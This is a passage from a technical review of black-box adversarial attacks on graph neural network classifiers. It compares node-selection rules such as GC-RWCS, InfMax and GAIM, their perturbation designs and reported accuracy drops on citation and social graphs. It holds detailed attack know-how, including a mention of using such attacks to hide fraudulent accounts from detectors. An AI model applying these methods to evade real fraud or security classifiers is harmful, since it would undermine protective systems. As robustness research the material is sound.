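To check their assumptions about thresholds, Ma and colleagues trained 1,000 GCNs on Cora and plotted histograms of $\theta_j$. A node's threshold varies between trained models because their weights and margins differ. This supports treating the threshold as uncertain even for an attacker who knows the dataset and the kind of model.

Submodularity requires $F$ to be concave, so the histogram must never rise to the right of zero, meaning that smaller positive thresholds must be at least as common as larger ones. A bell-shaped histogram that peaks at a positive value does not meet this condition, because it rises between zero and the peak.

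This may not hold for individual nodes. A paper whose neighbours all belong to its own subject should have a comfortable margin in nearly every trained model, so its thresholds should cluster around some positive value. Suppose they follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Altering one node with an influence of 0.1 then has a 2% chance of changing the paper's predicted subject. Altering a second such node raises the chance to 16%, so the second node adds about six times as much as the first. For this paper, concentrating the attack works better than spreading it out, and neither rule takes that into account.

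However, the attacker doesn't know which nodes have large margins. If it can't tell nodes apart, $F$ describes a node picked at random from the whole graph. That distribution mixes nodes close to changing class with nodes far from it, so its density can fall steadily from zero even if the densities for most individual nodes peak at a positive value. A single concave $F$ is therefore easier to defend as a summary of the attacker's uncertainty than as a description of each node. But real nodes differ in systematic ways. Those on the border between two subjects are probably easier to flip, and a rule that assigns every node the same distribution can't target them.

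### Should the attacker spread its nodes out?

The InfMax objectives explain why the best-performing rules in Ma and colleagues' four-community case study select nodes that are spread out. A short random walk usually stays within a densely linked community, so altered nodes in the same community influence many of the same targets. Once the influence on those targets is near the cap, a node in another community adds more to the objective.

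Whether it is better to spread seeds out or concentrate them depends on how influence spreads. Schoenebeck, Tao and Yu (2020), in *Think Globally, Act Locally*, analysed large random networks with communities, in which a person becomes active only after at least a fixed number of neighbours have done so. If that number is two or more, and the density of links meets certain conditions, the best strategy is to put all the seeds in one community. They also give an example of a submodular process in which the best strategy puts one seed in each community.

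The theorem covers a process with repeated rounds, so it does not apply directly to attacks on GNNs. But the 12-node graph behaves similarly in a single round. When the fixed threshold rises from 0.3 to 0.4, the best pair changes from one node in each of the graph's two pieces to two nodes in the same piece. An attacker limited to small feature changes may therefore do better by concentrating on one community, which InfMax-Unif will do only if its cap is high enough.

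### What a few queries could add

Ma and colleagues remark that an attacker could estimate the thresholds better with a few calls to the model. The attack would then no longer be strictly black-box, but the threshold formula shows how much the calls might help.

If the model returns a probability for each class, the attacker can compute every margin from the probabilities for the unaltered graph, because the logarithm of the ratio between two classes' probabilities equals the difference between their logits. The attacker still doesn't know the true classes, but it could use the predicted classes instead, which would be right for about 86% of nodes on Cora. It would then need only the differences between the values of $\eta_k$, which are the same for the whole graph. Cora has seven classes, so there are six independent differences.

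In the linearised model, one more query could reveal all six. The attacker alters a node, looks at another node that the altered one influences, and divides the change in each logit difference by the known influence. The attacker could then calculate the threshold of every node whose scores it had seen. A real GNN isn't linear, so the estimates would vary from node to node and the attacker would have to average many of them. Even so, there are few enough main unknowns that a handful of queries could greatly improve the choice of $S$.

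An attacker learns less from a model that returns only predicted classes. If the attacker alters a set $S$, node $j$'s threshold is probably at least $t_j(S)$ if its prediction stays the same, and probably lower if the prediction changes. Each trial narrows the range for every node that the altered set can influence, but the attacker would need several trials for precise values, and each would risk detection.

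The attacker in *GAIM* (2024) avoids queries altogether by estimating a node's influence with a surrogate, a model that stands in for the one it can't inspect. The surrogate is a simplified GCN without ReLU, so the search for a damaging perturbation becomes a linear programming problem, which computers can solve efficiently. An attacker could also use a linear surrogate to estimate margins and the effects of $\epsilon$. The more similar the surrogate was to the real model, the better the resulting thresholds would match the real ones.

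Better information about thresholds would also remove the mathematical basis for the guarantee. As the attacker becomes more certain of a node's threshold, the node's $F$ approaches a single jump at a positive value, which isn't concave. An attacker that knew the thresholds exactly could count errors correctly in the linearised model, but it would face the fixed-threshold problem again, where greedy selection can miss pairs such as $a_1$ and $a_2$. It would then have reason to compare groups of nodes as well as single ones.

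## How much damage do these rules do in tests, and how blind was the attacker?

The selection rules choose nodes using only the graph. Testing them also requires a way to change the chosen nodes, and in 2020 Ma and colleagues based that change on the model they were attacking. Not all of their accuracy figures therefore come from a strict black-box attack, although every rule in a given test had the same help.

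### The shared design

Ma and colleagues followed nearly the same procedure in 2020 and 2021. In each trial, they randomly assigned 60% of the nodes in Cora, Citeseer or Pubmed to training, 20% to validation and 20% to testing, and trained a model. They then altered 1% of the nodes and measured how far accuracy fell. Each result is an average over 40 trials. The 2020 appendix adds a 20% degree cap alongside the 10% and 30% caps.

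In the 2020 tests, the GCN had two layers, while JKNetConcat and JKNetMaxpool, the version of JK-Net that takes the largest value in each position, had seven. The tests compared RWCS, GC-RWCS, random selection, and rankings by degree, PageRank and betweenness. The cap applied to all of them, so ranking by degree means picking the best-connected nodes among those the attacker may still alter.

Individual results vary widely around these averages. In the 2020 tests on Cora, JKNetMaxpool's accuracy averaged 53.3% when GC-RWCS chose the nodes under the 10% cap, with a standard error of 1.9 points. Over 40 trials, that implies a standard deviation of about 12 points. A real attacker faces one trained model, so they could do much better or worse than the average.

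### What went into the perturbation

In 2020, Ma and colleagues built $\epsilon$ from the gradient of the loss. For feature $j$, they added up the gradient over all nodes:

$$g_j = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(H, y)}{\partial X_{ij}}, \qquad \epsilon_j = \begin{cases} \lambda \cdot \text{sign}(g_j) & \text{if } |g_j| \text{ is among the } J \text{ largest} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

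If $g_j$ is positive, raising feature $j$ slightly at every node would raise the total loss, so the attacker adds $\lambda$ to the feature. If $g_j$ is negative, the attacker subtracts $\lambda$. $J$ is 2% of the number of features, rounded down, which gives 28 of Cora's 1,433 features, 74 of Citeseer's 3,703 and 10 of Pubmed's 500.

Calculating $g_j$ requires the victim model's parameters and the true classes of the nodes in the loss, and a strict black-box attacker has neither. For this reason, one NeurIPS reviewer of Ma and colleagues' 2020 paper objected that the attack wasn't truly black-box.

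The individual features in these datasets have no readable meaning, so Ma and colleagues had to simulate the domain knowledge a real attacker would bring. They used the gradients only to pick a few features and a direction in which to change each one. On Cora, that choice amounts to about 220 bits of information. They argue that domain knowledge usually supplies information this coarse.

$g_j$ is a small amount of information, but it can be hard to get because it identifies the words to which one particular trained model is most sensitive, averaged over the whole graph. Someone who reads machine-learning papers could guess which words are typical of each subject, but those guesses would probably only partly match that list and do less damage.

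The objection therefore applies to the size of the damage in the 2020 tests, but much less to the comparison between rules, because Ma and colleagues calculated $\epsilon$ independently of the selected nodes and used the same vector for every rule.

### Replacing the victim with proxies

In their main tests in 2021, Ma and colleagues stopped using the victim's gradients and instead built $\epsilon$ from the average gradient of 20 GCNs they trained themselves. They used GCNs as proxies for all three types of victim model, so the attacker didn't need to match the victim's design. They also repeated the tests with $\epsilon$ built from the victim's gradients, as in 2020, and the ranking of the rules barely changed. This largely answers the reviewer's objection for the ranking.

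The attacker still knows a good deal in these tests:

| What building $\epsilon$ requires | Main tests, 2020 | Main tests, 2021 | Synthetic test, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full graph | Yes | Yes | No |
| Node features | Yes | Yes, to train the proxies | Only which few features matter |
| True classes | Yes, in the loss | Yes, to train the proxies | No |
| The victim's parameters | Yes, through its gradients | No | No |

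The selection rules need the full graph in every case. Access to labels is the most doubtful assumption in the 2021 column. An attacker could read some papers in a citation network and label them by hand, but a fraud detector's labels are the company's own records of who committed fraud, which outsiders rarely have.

The 2021 design is also slightly inconsistent about what the attacker can do. An attacker with 20 trained proxies could use them to estimate each node's margin, or to test candidate attack sets and count the errors. In these tests, it uses the proxies only for $\epsilon$ and chooses nodes without them. This is a reasonable way to measure how much an attacker can learn from the graph alone, but it probably understates what an attacker with those proxies could achieve.

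### A test without gradients

The only test in which the attacker used no trained model is in the 2020 appendix. Ma and colleagues generated two artificial graphs of 3,000 nodes with the Barabási-Albert model, in which each new node is more likely to link to nodes that already have many links. Every node had ten random positive features, and its class depended on whether a weighted sum of the features in its neighbourhood was above or below zero. The attacker knew a couple of the features with large weights but nothing about the GCN trained on the data.

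On the first graph under the 10% cap, the GCN's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 79.3% with random selection, 77.9% with degree, 74.9% with RWCS and 74.0% with GC-RWCS. Across both graphs and all three caps, GC-RWCS lowered accuracy more than random selection in all six cases and caused the largest drop in four. Degree caused the largest drop in the other two, by 0.4 and 0.1 points.

This shows that the attack can work without gradients, but the conditions favoured it. The attacker changed a couple of features out of ten, a much larger share than the 2% it changed in the citation networks. The classes also followed a simple rule that adds up neighbours' features, which is close to how a GCN works and to the linear theory behind the selection rules. In a real dataset, the attacker would be less sure which features matter, and a feature might indicate different classes in different parts of the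 graph.

### How strong was the perturbation?

In the main 2020 tests, Ma and colleagues set the perturbation strength $\lambda$ to 1. The value for 2021 is less certain because the text of their appendix gives $\lambda = 10$, but the figure that shows results at different strengths runs only from 0 to 1.

If 10 is correct, the figure never reaches the strength used in the main tests. But 10 could be a mistake in the text, or the two numbers could use different scales. The results suggest the attack was stronger than in 2020. On Cora with the 10% cap, random selection lowered the GCN's accuracy by 7.9 points in 2021, compared with 4.3 points in 2020, even though $\epsilon$ no longer came from the victim. The new way of building $\epsilon$ may account for part of that difference, so this doesn't settle the question.

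The uncertainty matters because the best rule depends on $\lambda$. It also means that the 2020 and 2021 accuracies aren't directly comparable.

Either value of $\lambda$ can produce impossible data. *GAIM* lists the features of all three citation networks as binary, meaning that a paper either contains a word or doesn't. With $\lambda = 1$, some changes produce valid data, such as adding a missing word, but subtracting 1 from a feature of 0 gives $-1$. With $\lambda = 10$, every changed feature takes a value that no real paper could have. A website that checked its inputs would reject such a record, so the attacker in these tests must be able to write arbitrary numbers into the model's input.

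### How much comes from choosing the nodes?

The table shows the accuracy, in percent, that Ma and colleagues reported in 2020 with the 10% cap. It leaves out PageRank, which did about as well as RWCS against most of the models.

| Dataset and model | No attack | Random | Degree | Betweenness | RWCS | GC-RWCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 85.6 | 81.3 | 78.2 | 79.7 | 79.5 | 78.5 |
| Cora, JKNetConcat | 86.2 | 68.8 | 60.7 | 60.5 | 71.2 | 52.7 |
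| Cora, JKNetMaxpool | 85.8 | 68.8 | 59.9 | 60.3 | 69.9 | 53.3 |
| Cora, GAT | 87.8 | 72.9 | 66.5 | 64.8 | 71.1 | 58.1 |
| Citeseer, GCN | 75.1 | 71.3 | 67.5 | 68.9 | 69.9 | 65.1 |
| Citeseer, JKNetConcat | 72.9 | 60.8 | 52.5 | 53.5 | 60.8 | 46.6 |
| Citeseer, JKNetMaxpool | 73.2 | 61.7 | 53.7 | 55.1 | 62.2 | 48.2 |
| Citeseer, GAT | 76.9 | 70.0 | 63.3 | 65.2 | 69.2 | 58.3 |
| Pubmed, GCN | 85.7 | 82.0 | 78.9 | 78.5 | 79.8 | 77.3 |
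| Pubmed, JKNetConcat | 85.8 | 75.9 | 63.4 | 67.1 | 70.7 | 62.1 |
| Pubmed, JKNetMaxpool | 85.7 | 75.4 | 63.3 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 60.6 |
| Pubmed, GAT | 85.2 | 73.9 | 66.7 | 63.4 | 69.4 | 58.9 |

The largest drop in the table is 33.5 points, for GC-RWCS against JKNetConcat on Cora. Only part of it comes from the choice of nodes. Altering 27 permitted nodes chosen at random caused a drop of 17.4 points, a little over half of the total. Choosing nodes by degree, the number of neighbours each has, added 8.1 points, and using GC-RWCS instead of degree added another 8.0, about a quarter of the total.

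If the test nodes are typical of the whole graph, a drop of 33.5 points means about 907 extra errors on Cora, or roughly 34 per altered node, compared with about 17 for random selection.

Ma and colleagues state that GC-RWCS caused an accuracy drop at least 70% larger than random selection did in most cases. This holds for 16 of the 18 combinations of dataset, model and cap in their main results (those with the GCN and the two JK-Nets, under the 10% and 30% caps). In the two exceptions, both with the GCN on Cora, the drop was about 65% larger. The ratio can be misleading when the drops are small. On Citeseer with the 30% cap, the GCN's accuracy fell 2.5 points under random selection and 7.3 under GC-RWCS, which is nearly three times as much but less than 5 points more.

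A stricter cap reduces the damage but does not eliminate it. When the cap went from 10% to 30%, the drop that GC-RWCS caused in JKNetConcat shrank from 33.5 to 27.1 points on Cora and from 23.7 to 16.6 on Pubmed, but only from 26.3 to 23.9 on Citeseer.

With the looser 10% cap, RWCS did worse than random selection against both JK-Nets on Cora and slightly worse against JKNetMaxpool on Citeseer, but it beat random selection against all four models on Pubmed. The failure described earlier can therefore occur without the strictest cap, though it was more common with that cap.

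### Where simple rules do as well

Choosing nodes by degree is the obvious alternative to GC-RWCS, since it takes no theory and almost no computing. In the 2020 tests on Cora, it beat GC-RWCS against the GCN by 0.3 points with the 10% cap and 0.1 points with the 20% cap, and the two tied at 30%. These gaps are smaller than the standard errors, so the two rules appear equally good there.

GC-RWCS left the model with the lowest accuracy in 16 of the 18 combinations in the main 2020 results, and it was significantly better than the second-best rule in 14. On Pubmed with the 10% cap, its leads of 1.2 points when attacking the GCN and 1.3 points when attacking JKNetConcat were not statistically significant.

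Another NeurIPS reviewer of Ma and colleagues' 2020 paper thought that many of the improvements over the simpler rules were minor. The main results support this view for the GCN, where GC-RWCS never beat the best simple rule by more than 2.6 points. For the two JK-Nets, its lead ranged from 1.3 to 7.8 points, which is harder to dismiss. The comparison also somewhat favors the simple rules, because the best one was sometimes degree and sometimes betweenness, and an attacker couldn't know in advance which to use.

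### What the InfMax rules added

The 2021 tests included the two InfMax rules. On Cora with the 10% cap, the results of Ma and colleagues for the GCN included these:

| Selection rule, 2021 | Accuracy (%) | Drop (points) | Drop relative to random |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.5 | | |
| Random | 77.6 | 7.9 | 1.0 |
| Betweenness | 72.4 | 13.1 | 1.7 |
| GC-RWCS | 70.0 | 15.5 | 2.0 |
| InfMax-Unif | 68.8 | 16.7 | 2.1 |

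InfMax-Unif did best of these, beating GC-RWCS by 1.2 points. That is about 32 more errors if the test nodes are typical, or just over one per altered node. The two rules are so similar that a small gap is to be expected.

Here too, random selection produced nearly half of the largest drop. For a two-layer GCN, the best rule beat random selection by 8.8 points, compared with 3.1 points in the same setting in 2020. Choosing nodes well therefore mattered more with the stronger attack, as the theory predicts.

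### Why the GCN held up better

The model under attack mattered at least as much as the selection rule. In 2020 tests on Cora, altering random nodes damaged JKNetConcat more than twice as much as the best rule damaged the GCN. The NeurIPS reviewer who found the gains minor also asked Ma and colleagues why the attack was weaker against the GCN.

Depth is one likely reason, because a change can spread across seven edges in these JK-Nets but only two in the GCN. *GAIM* tested the same rules in 2024 but gave every model two layers. On Cora, random selection lowered accuracy by 8.5 points on JKNetMaxpool and 3.7 on the GCN. In the 2020 test, where JKNetMaxpool had seven layers, the drops were 17.0 and 4.3 points. The gap between the models shrank from 12.7 points to 4.8, which fits the explanation, although some of the gap remained and the two tests also differed in other ways.

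Depth can't explain the results for GATs. In *GAIM*'s tests, random selection lowered a two-layer GAT's accuracy by 13.4 points on Cora and 19.0 on Pubmed, compared with 3.7 for the GCN on both. The gap was far greater on Reddit, a graph of 232,965 nodes, where altering 0.1% of the nodes at random lowered the GAT's accuracy from 93.4% to 44.5% and the GCN's only from 94.1% to 93.8%.

Extreme feature values may cause a GAT to give an altered node much more weight in its neighbours' averages, which can't happen in a GCN. Neither paper tested this explanation directly. The GAT result on Reddit also had a standard deviation of 19.6 points between trials. Reddit's features have no natural limits, which allowed large perturbations.

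### How much the settings matter

In 2020, Ma and colleagues ran GC-RWCS with every walk length $L$ from 3 to 7, and accuracy typically varied by less than 2 points. On Cora with the 10% cap, JKNetConcat's accuracy ranged from 52.1% with $L = 3$ to 54.3% with $L = 6$.

Matching $L$ to the real number of layers didn't help against the seven-layer JK-Nets, where GC-RWCS did better with $L = 3$ or 4 than with $L = 7$. This makes sense for a model that combines the outputs of all its layers, because much of the influence travels along shorter paths. The tests didn't include $L = 2$, the GCN's actual depth.

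A 2-point change is small compared with the total damage but can reverse a close ranking. On Pubmed with the 10% cap, GC-RWCS did more damage than degree to JKNetConcat with $L = 3$ or 4, but less with $L = 5$, 6 or 7. The main results use $L = 4$, one of the values that favoured GC-RWCS.

In their 2020 paper, Ma and colleagues don't vary the other two settings of GC-RWCS, $l$ (the number of entries kept in each row) and $k$ (the exclusion distance). A NeurIPS reviewer had asked them to test $k$ in more detail.

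In 2021, Ma and colleagues examined the effect of the InfMax settings, $a$ and $\sigma$. InfMax-Unif is no better than RWCS when $a$ is 1 or more. A very large $\sigma$ has nearly the same effect on InfMax-Norm, because the normal curve is almost straight over a short distance. An attacker who chooses these settings badly can therefore lose the rule's whole advantage over RWCS. The best values depend on how easily the perturbation flips nodes, which a strict black-box attacker can't measure. It can avoid the worst mistakes by keeping $a$ well below 1, but has no direct way to find the best value.

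### A re-test that disagrees

*GAIM* proposes a rival attack that fits the perturbation to each node, and it includes all four of the earlier rules for comparison. The tests used two-layer models, 20 trials and the parameter settings of the original papers. For the earlier rules, $\epsilon$ again came from 20 proxy GCNs. The accuracies with the 10% cap, published in 2024, were:

| Dataset and model | No attack | Random | Degree | GC-RWCS | InfMax-Unif | InfMax-Norm |
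|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, JKNetMaxpool | 88.0 | 79.5 | 72.3 | 80.0 | 79.9 | 80.1 |
| Cora, GCN | 86.3 | 82.6 | 80.0 | 83.1 | 83.5 | 83.6 |
| Cora, GAT | 85.0 | 71.6 | 64.1 | 54.4 | 52.7 | 54.3 |
| Citeseer, JKNetMaxpool | 75.9 | 70.5 | 61.6 | 59.6 | 59.5 | 59.2 |
| Citeseer, GCN | 74.9 | 70.9 | 65.8 | 65.8 | 65.1 | 64.9 |
| Citeseer, GAT | 74.6 | 68.8 | 61.6 | 60.1 | 60.2 | 60.0 |
| Pubmed, JKNetMaxpool | 86.1 | 79.1 | 66.1 | 83.8 | 83.9 | 84.0 |
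| Pubmed, GCN | 85.0 | 81.3 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 81.8 | 81.8 |
| Pubmed, GAT | 85.1 | 66.1 | 53.7 | 78.9 | 78.5 | 78.1 |

On Citeseer, and against the GAT on Cora, the three corrected rules clearly beat random selection and matched or beat selection by degree, as in the earlier papers. In the other five rows, all three did worse than random selection.

The 2020 and 2024 results differ most for the GAT on Pubmed. In 2020, GC-RWCS lowered its accuracy by 26.3 points and random selection lowered it by 11.3. In the 2024 test, GC-RWCS lowered it by 6.2 points and random selection by 19.0.

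A weaker perturbation doesn't explain this. Ranking by degree lowered the GCN's accuracy on Pubmed by 10.7 points in the 2024 test and 6.8 points in the 2020 test, so the perturbation was apparently at least as strong in the later one. Depth doesn't explain it either, since the GCN had two layers both times. The Cora graph was smaller in 2024, with 2,485 nodes instead of 2,708, but Pubmed was the same size in both tests. That leaves a difference in the code or detailed set-up that affected which nodes the rules picked. The published numbers don't show which paper, if either, contains a mistake.

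None of the three papers is a neutral test, because each proposed a rule that came out best overall. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) warns that researchers often test a new attack under more favourable conditions than the attacks they compare it with. It re-tested seven well-known attacks in more than 453,000 experiments and found that the choice of target nodes and the way the victim model was trained could completely distort the comparison. Those attacks aim at particular nodes and use training labels, and they don't include RWCS, GC-RWCS or InfMax. The warning still applies here, because two groups ran the same rules on the same dataset and reached opposite conclusions.

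Ranking by degree has the most consistent record. It beat random selection across all citation networks, models and caps in the 2020 tests, and in every row of the 2024 table. An attacker that can't check its choice against the victim model might reasonably prefer degree to a rule that helped more in most tests but did worse than random selection in others.

### Larger graphs and other models

*GAIM* also tested two larger graphs, Flickr (89,250 nodes) and Reddit, but left out RWCS, GC-RWCS and both InfMax rules there, citing problems of scale. Scale is a real problem for GC-RWCS and the InfMax rules if the attacker stores $M^L$ in full. On Reddit, that matrix could have up to 54 billion entries and take about 217 gigabytes at four bytes each. But RWCS doesn't need the matrix, and its scores are quick to calculate even with Reddit's 11.6 million edges.

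PageRank gives some idea of how RWCS might have done, because it is a weighted average of RWCS scores. In the 2024 tests on Reddit, with 0.1% of nodes altered, PageRank lowered the GCN's accuracy from 94.1% to 92.4%, while degree lowered it only to 93.7%. Against the GAT, degree lowered accuracy from 93.4% to 33.1%, and PageRank lowered it to 47.7%. On Flickr, the simple rules lowered the GCN's accuracy from 51.9% to between 46.1% and 47.3%, compared with 48.0% for random selection. So on these graphs, the rules that use the graph gained little over random selection against a GCN, though the attacker altered a much smaller share of the nodes here.

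Other researchers have used the rules outside node classification. *Revisiting Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification* (2022) uses RWCS and GC-RWCS, with $\lambda = 0.1$, as baselines for attacks on models that classify whole graphs, such as molecules. A rule that counts how many nodes an attack can flip has no clear meaning there, because the model makes only one prediction per graph.

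No study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested these rules on heterophilous graphs, in which linked nodes tend to belong to different classes. Ngo and colleagues used two such graphs, Squirrel and Chameleon, but only for other attacks. The estimates of influence might still hold on heterophilous graphs, because the random-walk formula describes how the model mixes features and doesn't assume that neighbours share a class. But the thresholds for flipping nodes could be very different, and a cap or $l$ that suits Cora might not suit these graphs.

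Tests on graph transformers also seem to be missing. In these models, learned attention can let each node use information from distant nodes directly, so a short random walk along the edges may be a poor predictor of which nodes influence which.

No test shows how quickly these rules' rankings would get worse if the attacker saw only part of the graph. Missing edges would distort the degrees and walks on which every rule here depends. The nearest recent work is *Blackknife* (Gao, Ren and colleagues, 2026), in which the attacker makes no queries and sees only the immediate neighbourhoods of the nodes it attacks, along with those nodes' features and true classes. It trains a surrogate on the visible edges and uses it to decide which edges to swap. *Blackknife* reports competitive success rates against five types of model and three defences. Its graphs contain several types of node and edge,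 and the attack changes edges instead of features, so the results don't show how well RWCS or InfMax would choose nodes with the same limited view. They suggest, however, that an attacker may not need the whole graph if it has labels and can train a surrogate.

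## What is gained by fitting the change to each node?

Under the rules described so far, the attacker chooses the nodes and then adds the same $\epsilon$ to all of them. But a change that causes errors in one part of the graph may cause few in another. In *GAIM*, the attacker chooses the nodes together with a separate change for each one, keeps to the same node and degree limits, and makes no queries.

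### How GAIM chooses nodes and changes

The attacker predicts what a change will do with a surrogate called a simplified graph convolution (SGC), the GCN without ReLU mentioned earlier. The attack has six steps:

1. Train the SGC on the target graph, and strike out every node above the degree limit.
2. For each remaining node $i$, look at every node $j$ within a few edges of it. For each class other than the one the surrogate predicts for $j$, find the permitted change to $i$ that most favours that class at $j$.
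3. Record which nodes would change class, and which class they would move to.
4. Count the nodes that $i$ could push to each class. The largest count is the influence score of $i$.
5. Merge the changes behind that count into one, using the feature changes that occur most often.
6. Select the $r$ nodes with the highest scores, without counting any affected node twice.

Step 2 takes little compute because the surrogate is linear. Let $t_{ji}$ be the influence of node $i$ on node $j$ in the surrogate, and let $w_{dc}$ be the amount by which one unit of feature $d$ raises the logit of class $c$. Suppose the surrogate predicts class $a$ for node $j$. Changing each feature $d$ of node $i$ by $\epsilon_d$ lets class $c$ overtake class $a$ if

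$$t_{ji} \sum_{d} (w_{dc} - w_{da}) \, \epsilon_d > H_{ja} - H_{jc}$$

The attacker maximizes the left-hand side while keeping each feature within its valid range and, on the citation networks, changing at most 2% of the features. Each feature contributes to the sum independently, so the attacker moves each one to the end of its range that increases the sum, then keeps the changes with the largest gains. *GAIM* presents this as a linear program, but sorting the changes by gain is enough to solve it.

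The InfMax rules depend on an assumed distribution for the influence needed to flip a node. GAIM can calculate that influence for the surrogate by dividing the right-hand side by the sum on the left. Like the GC-RWCS score, though, its score doesn't count nodes that flip only when several altered nodes act together.

The formula also shows that the best changes are not very specific to each node. The factor $t_{ji}$ multiplies every feature's contribution equally, so it doesn't affect which features rank highest. For a given node $i$, the best change depends on the classes $a$ and $c$ but on nothing else about node $j$. With Cora's seven classes, that leaves at most 42 possible changes per altered node. Most papers also lack most words, so the most useful words to add will be similar across papers. Fitting the change to a node therefore mainly means choosing a direction that suits the nodes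 around it.

### Why the changes at one node must agree

If $\mathcal{M}_{ic}$ is the set of nearby nodes that some permitted change to $i$ would push to class $c$, the influence score is

$$\text{score}(i) = \max_{c} |\mathcal{M}_{ic}|$$

The score takes the largest count instead of adding up the counts for all classes, because all the feature changes at a node should push its neighbours towards the same wrong class. *GAIM* calls this "perturbation consistency".

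For example, suppose that node $i$ has an influence of 0.25 on each of four neighbours, that the surrogate puts all four in class A, and that the attacker may add two words. The words $b_1$ and $b_2$ each raise the logit of class B by 1 and lower that of class C by 1 per unit of influence, while $c_1$ and $c_2$ do the reverse. Class A leads B by 0.4 at two of the neighbours and leads C by 0.4 at the other two. At each neighbour, A's lead over the remaining class is far larger.

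Adding $b_1$ and $b_2$ raises B by 0.5 and flips the first two neighbours. Adding $c_1$ and $c_2$ flips the other two. An attacker that ignored consistency would give the node a score of 4, but if it merged the changes by taking one word from each pair, their effects would cancel and no neighbour would flip. An attacker that requires consistency gives the node a score of 2, adds both $b$ words and flips two neighbours. The ranking also improves, because another node that could push three neighbours to class B now scores higher than this one.

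The earlier rules didn't need this condition, since a shared $\epsilon$ pushes every node in the same direction. GAIM lets the direction differ from one altered node to another. A shared change that pushes predictions towards one class causes no errors among the nodes that belong to that class. If the classes were equal in size, that would protect a third of the nodes on Pubmed, which has three classes, and a seventh on Cora, which has seven.

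*GAIM* is not entirely clear about whether it calculates the score before or after merging the changes. The formula uses the separate changes, while an overview of the method applies the merged change before scoring. Scoring after the merge is safer, because the merged change may flip fewer nodes than the separate changes would.

### Attacks on a single class

Two variants of the attack differ only in which nodes they count. Type I is meant to lower the model's accuracy on one class, so it counts only nodes that the surrogate currently places in that class. Type II is meant to make the model assign as many nodes as possible to one class, so it counts only nodes that a change would push into that class. If the class is "fraudulent", an attacker would use Type I to hide fraudulent accounts and Type II to overwhelm investigators with false alarms.

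Type I lowered accuracy on the attacked classes by an average of 69.4% on Cora, 35.9% on Citeseer, 41.6% on Pubmed, 20.4% on Flickr and 92.6% on Reddit. These averages appear to cover the three most affected classes in each dataset, so an attacker attacking a particular class should expect a smaller drop on every dataset except Pubmed, which has only three classes. Type II had a weaker effect because it is harder to get a node misclassified as one chosen class than as any wrong class.

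### How much more damage does GAIM do?

The main tests of *GAIM* used the 10% degree cap and altered 1% of the nodes in the citation networks and 0.1% in Flickr and Reddit. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost. The second column gives the best result among degree, PageRank and betweenness, and the third gives the best among RWCS, GC-RWCS and the two InfMax rules.

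| Dataset and model | Best simple ranking | Best of the four rules | GAIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, JKNetMaxpool | 15.7 | 8.1 | 23.4 |
| Cora, GCN | 6.3 | 5.6 | 18.7 |
| Cora, GAT | 20.9 | 32.3 | 23.8 |
| Citeseer, JKNetMaxpool | 14.3 | 16.7 | 24.8 |
| Citeseer, GCN | 9.1 | 10.0 | 17.8 |
| Citeseer, GAT | 13.0 | 14.6 | 18.8 |
| Pubmed, JKNetMaxpool | 20.0 | 3.8 | 33.7 |
| Pubmed, GCN | 10.7 | 4.3 | 23.9 |
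| Pubmed, GAT | 31.4 | 7.0 | 37.3 |
| Flickr, JKNetMaxpool | 5.0 | Not tested | 7.0 |
| Flickr, GCN | 5.8 | Not tested | 7.4 |
| Flickr, GAT | 9.3 | Not tested | 11.8 |
| Reddit, JKNetMaxpool | 2.3 | Not tested | 19.5 |
| Reddit, GCN | 1.7 | Not tested | 21.0 |
| Reddit, GAT | 60.3 | Not tested | 77.0 |

GAIM did the most damage in 14 of the 15 rows. (The paper's text says GAIM caused an average drop of 13.0 points on Pubmed, but the accuracies in its table give 31.6.) Degree is the fairest comparison because it was the best simple ranking in all nine citation rows and avoided the odd failures of the four rules. GAIM beat degree by an average of 9.0 points in those nine rows.

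The exception is the GAT on Cora, where GC-RWCS and both InfMax rules beat GAIM by 6.8 to 8.5 points. An SGC has no attention, so it may be a poor guide to how influence spreads in a GAT. The shared change can also push features outside their valid range, which GAIM doesn't allow, and GATs seem to be sensitive to large values. In *Single-Node Attacks for Fooling Graph Neural Networks*, Finkelshtein, Baskin and colleagues (2020) raised the cap on how far each feature could move on Pubmed, and a GAT lost much more accuracy than three other designs. But choosing nodes by degree, with the same shared change, did worse than GAIM on Cora, so the choice of nodes must have mattered too.

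Altering more nodes made the attack much stronger. When GAIM altered 5% of the nodes, the GCN's accuracy averaged 24.5% over the three citation networks, not far above the 21% that random guessing would give. Letting GAIM change a larger share of the features helped less, and the benefit soon levelled off.

### Are the changes realistic?

Keeping each feature in its valid range makes GAIM's changes more believable than a shared $\epsilon$ that subtracts a word a paper never contained. But GAIM may still change 28 of the 1,433 possible words in a Cora paper. An average paper has only about 19 of them, according to Finkelshtein and colleagues, so the changes could more than double the number of words in a typical paper. Finkelshtein and colleagues capped their own attack on Cora at 1% of the features, or 14 words, so that an altered paper would not stand out.

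Sources also disagree about Pubmed's features. *GAIM* lists them as binary, while Finkelshtein and colleagues describe them as weighted word frequencies whose non-zero values average 0.04. If *GAIM* changed these features from 0 to 1 without converting the data, each change was about 25 times the average non-zero value, which would partly explain the large drops on Pubmed.

GAIM's leads are largest on Reddit, which has a similar problem. Its features are embedding coordinates, which have no natural limits, so GAIM used the smallest and largest values anywhere in the data as limits. Finkelshtein and colleagues point out that when features are text embeddings, altering a few coordinates may not correspond to any text a person could write. In that case, an attacker who can only write posts could not carry out the attack.

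### Better nodes or better changes?

*GAIM* includes an ablation study, which removes one part of the method at a time. Replacing the fitted changes with one shared change weakened the attack by 7.41 points on average, and dropping perturbation consistency weakened it by 4.12 points. The full method's average lead over degree is 9.0 points, so the 7.41-point drop suggests that most of the gain comes from better changes.

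The GCN on Cora shows what the study can and cannot separate. Its accuracy without an attack was 86.3%, and the attacks lowered it to these levels:

| Nodes chosen by | Shared change | Fitted change |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 82.6 | Not tested |
| GC-RWCS | 83.1 | Not tested |
| Degree | 80.0 | Not tested |
| GAIM | 77.7 | 67.4 |

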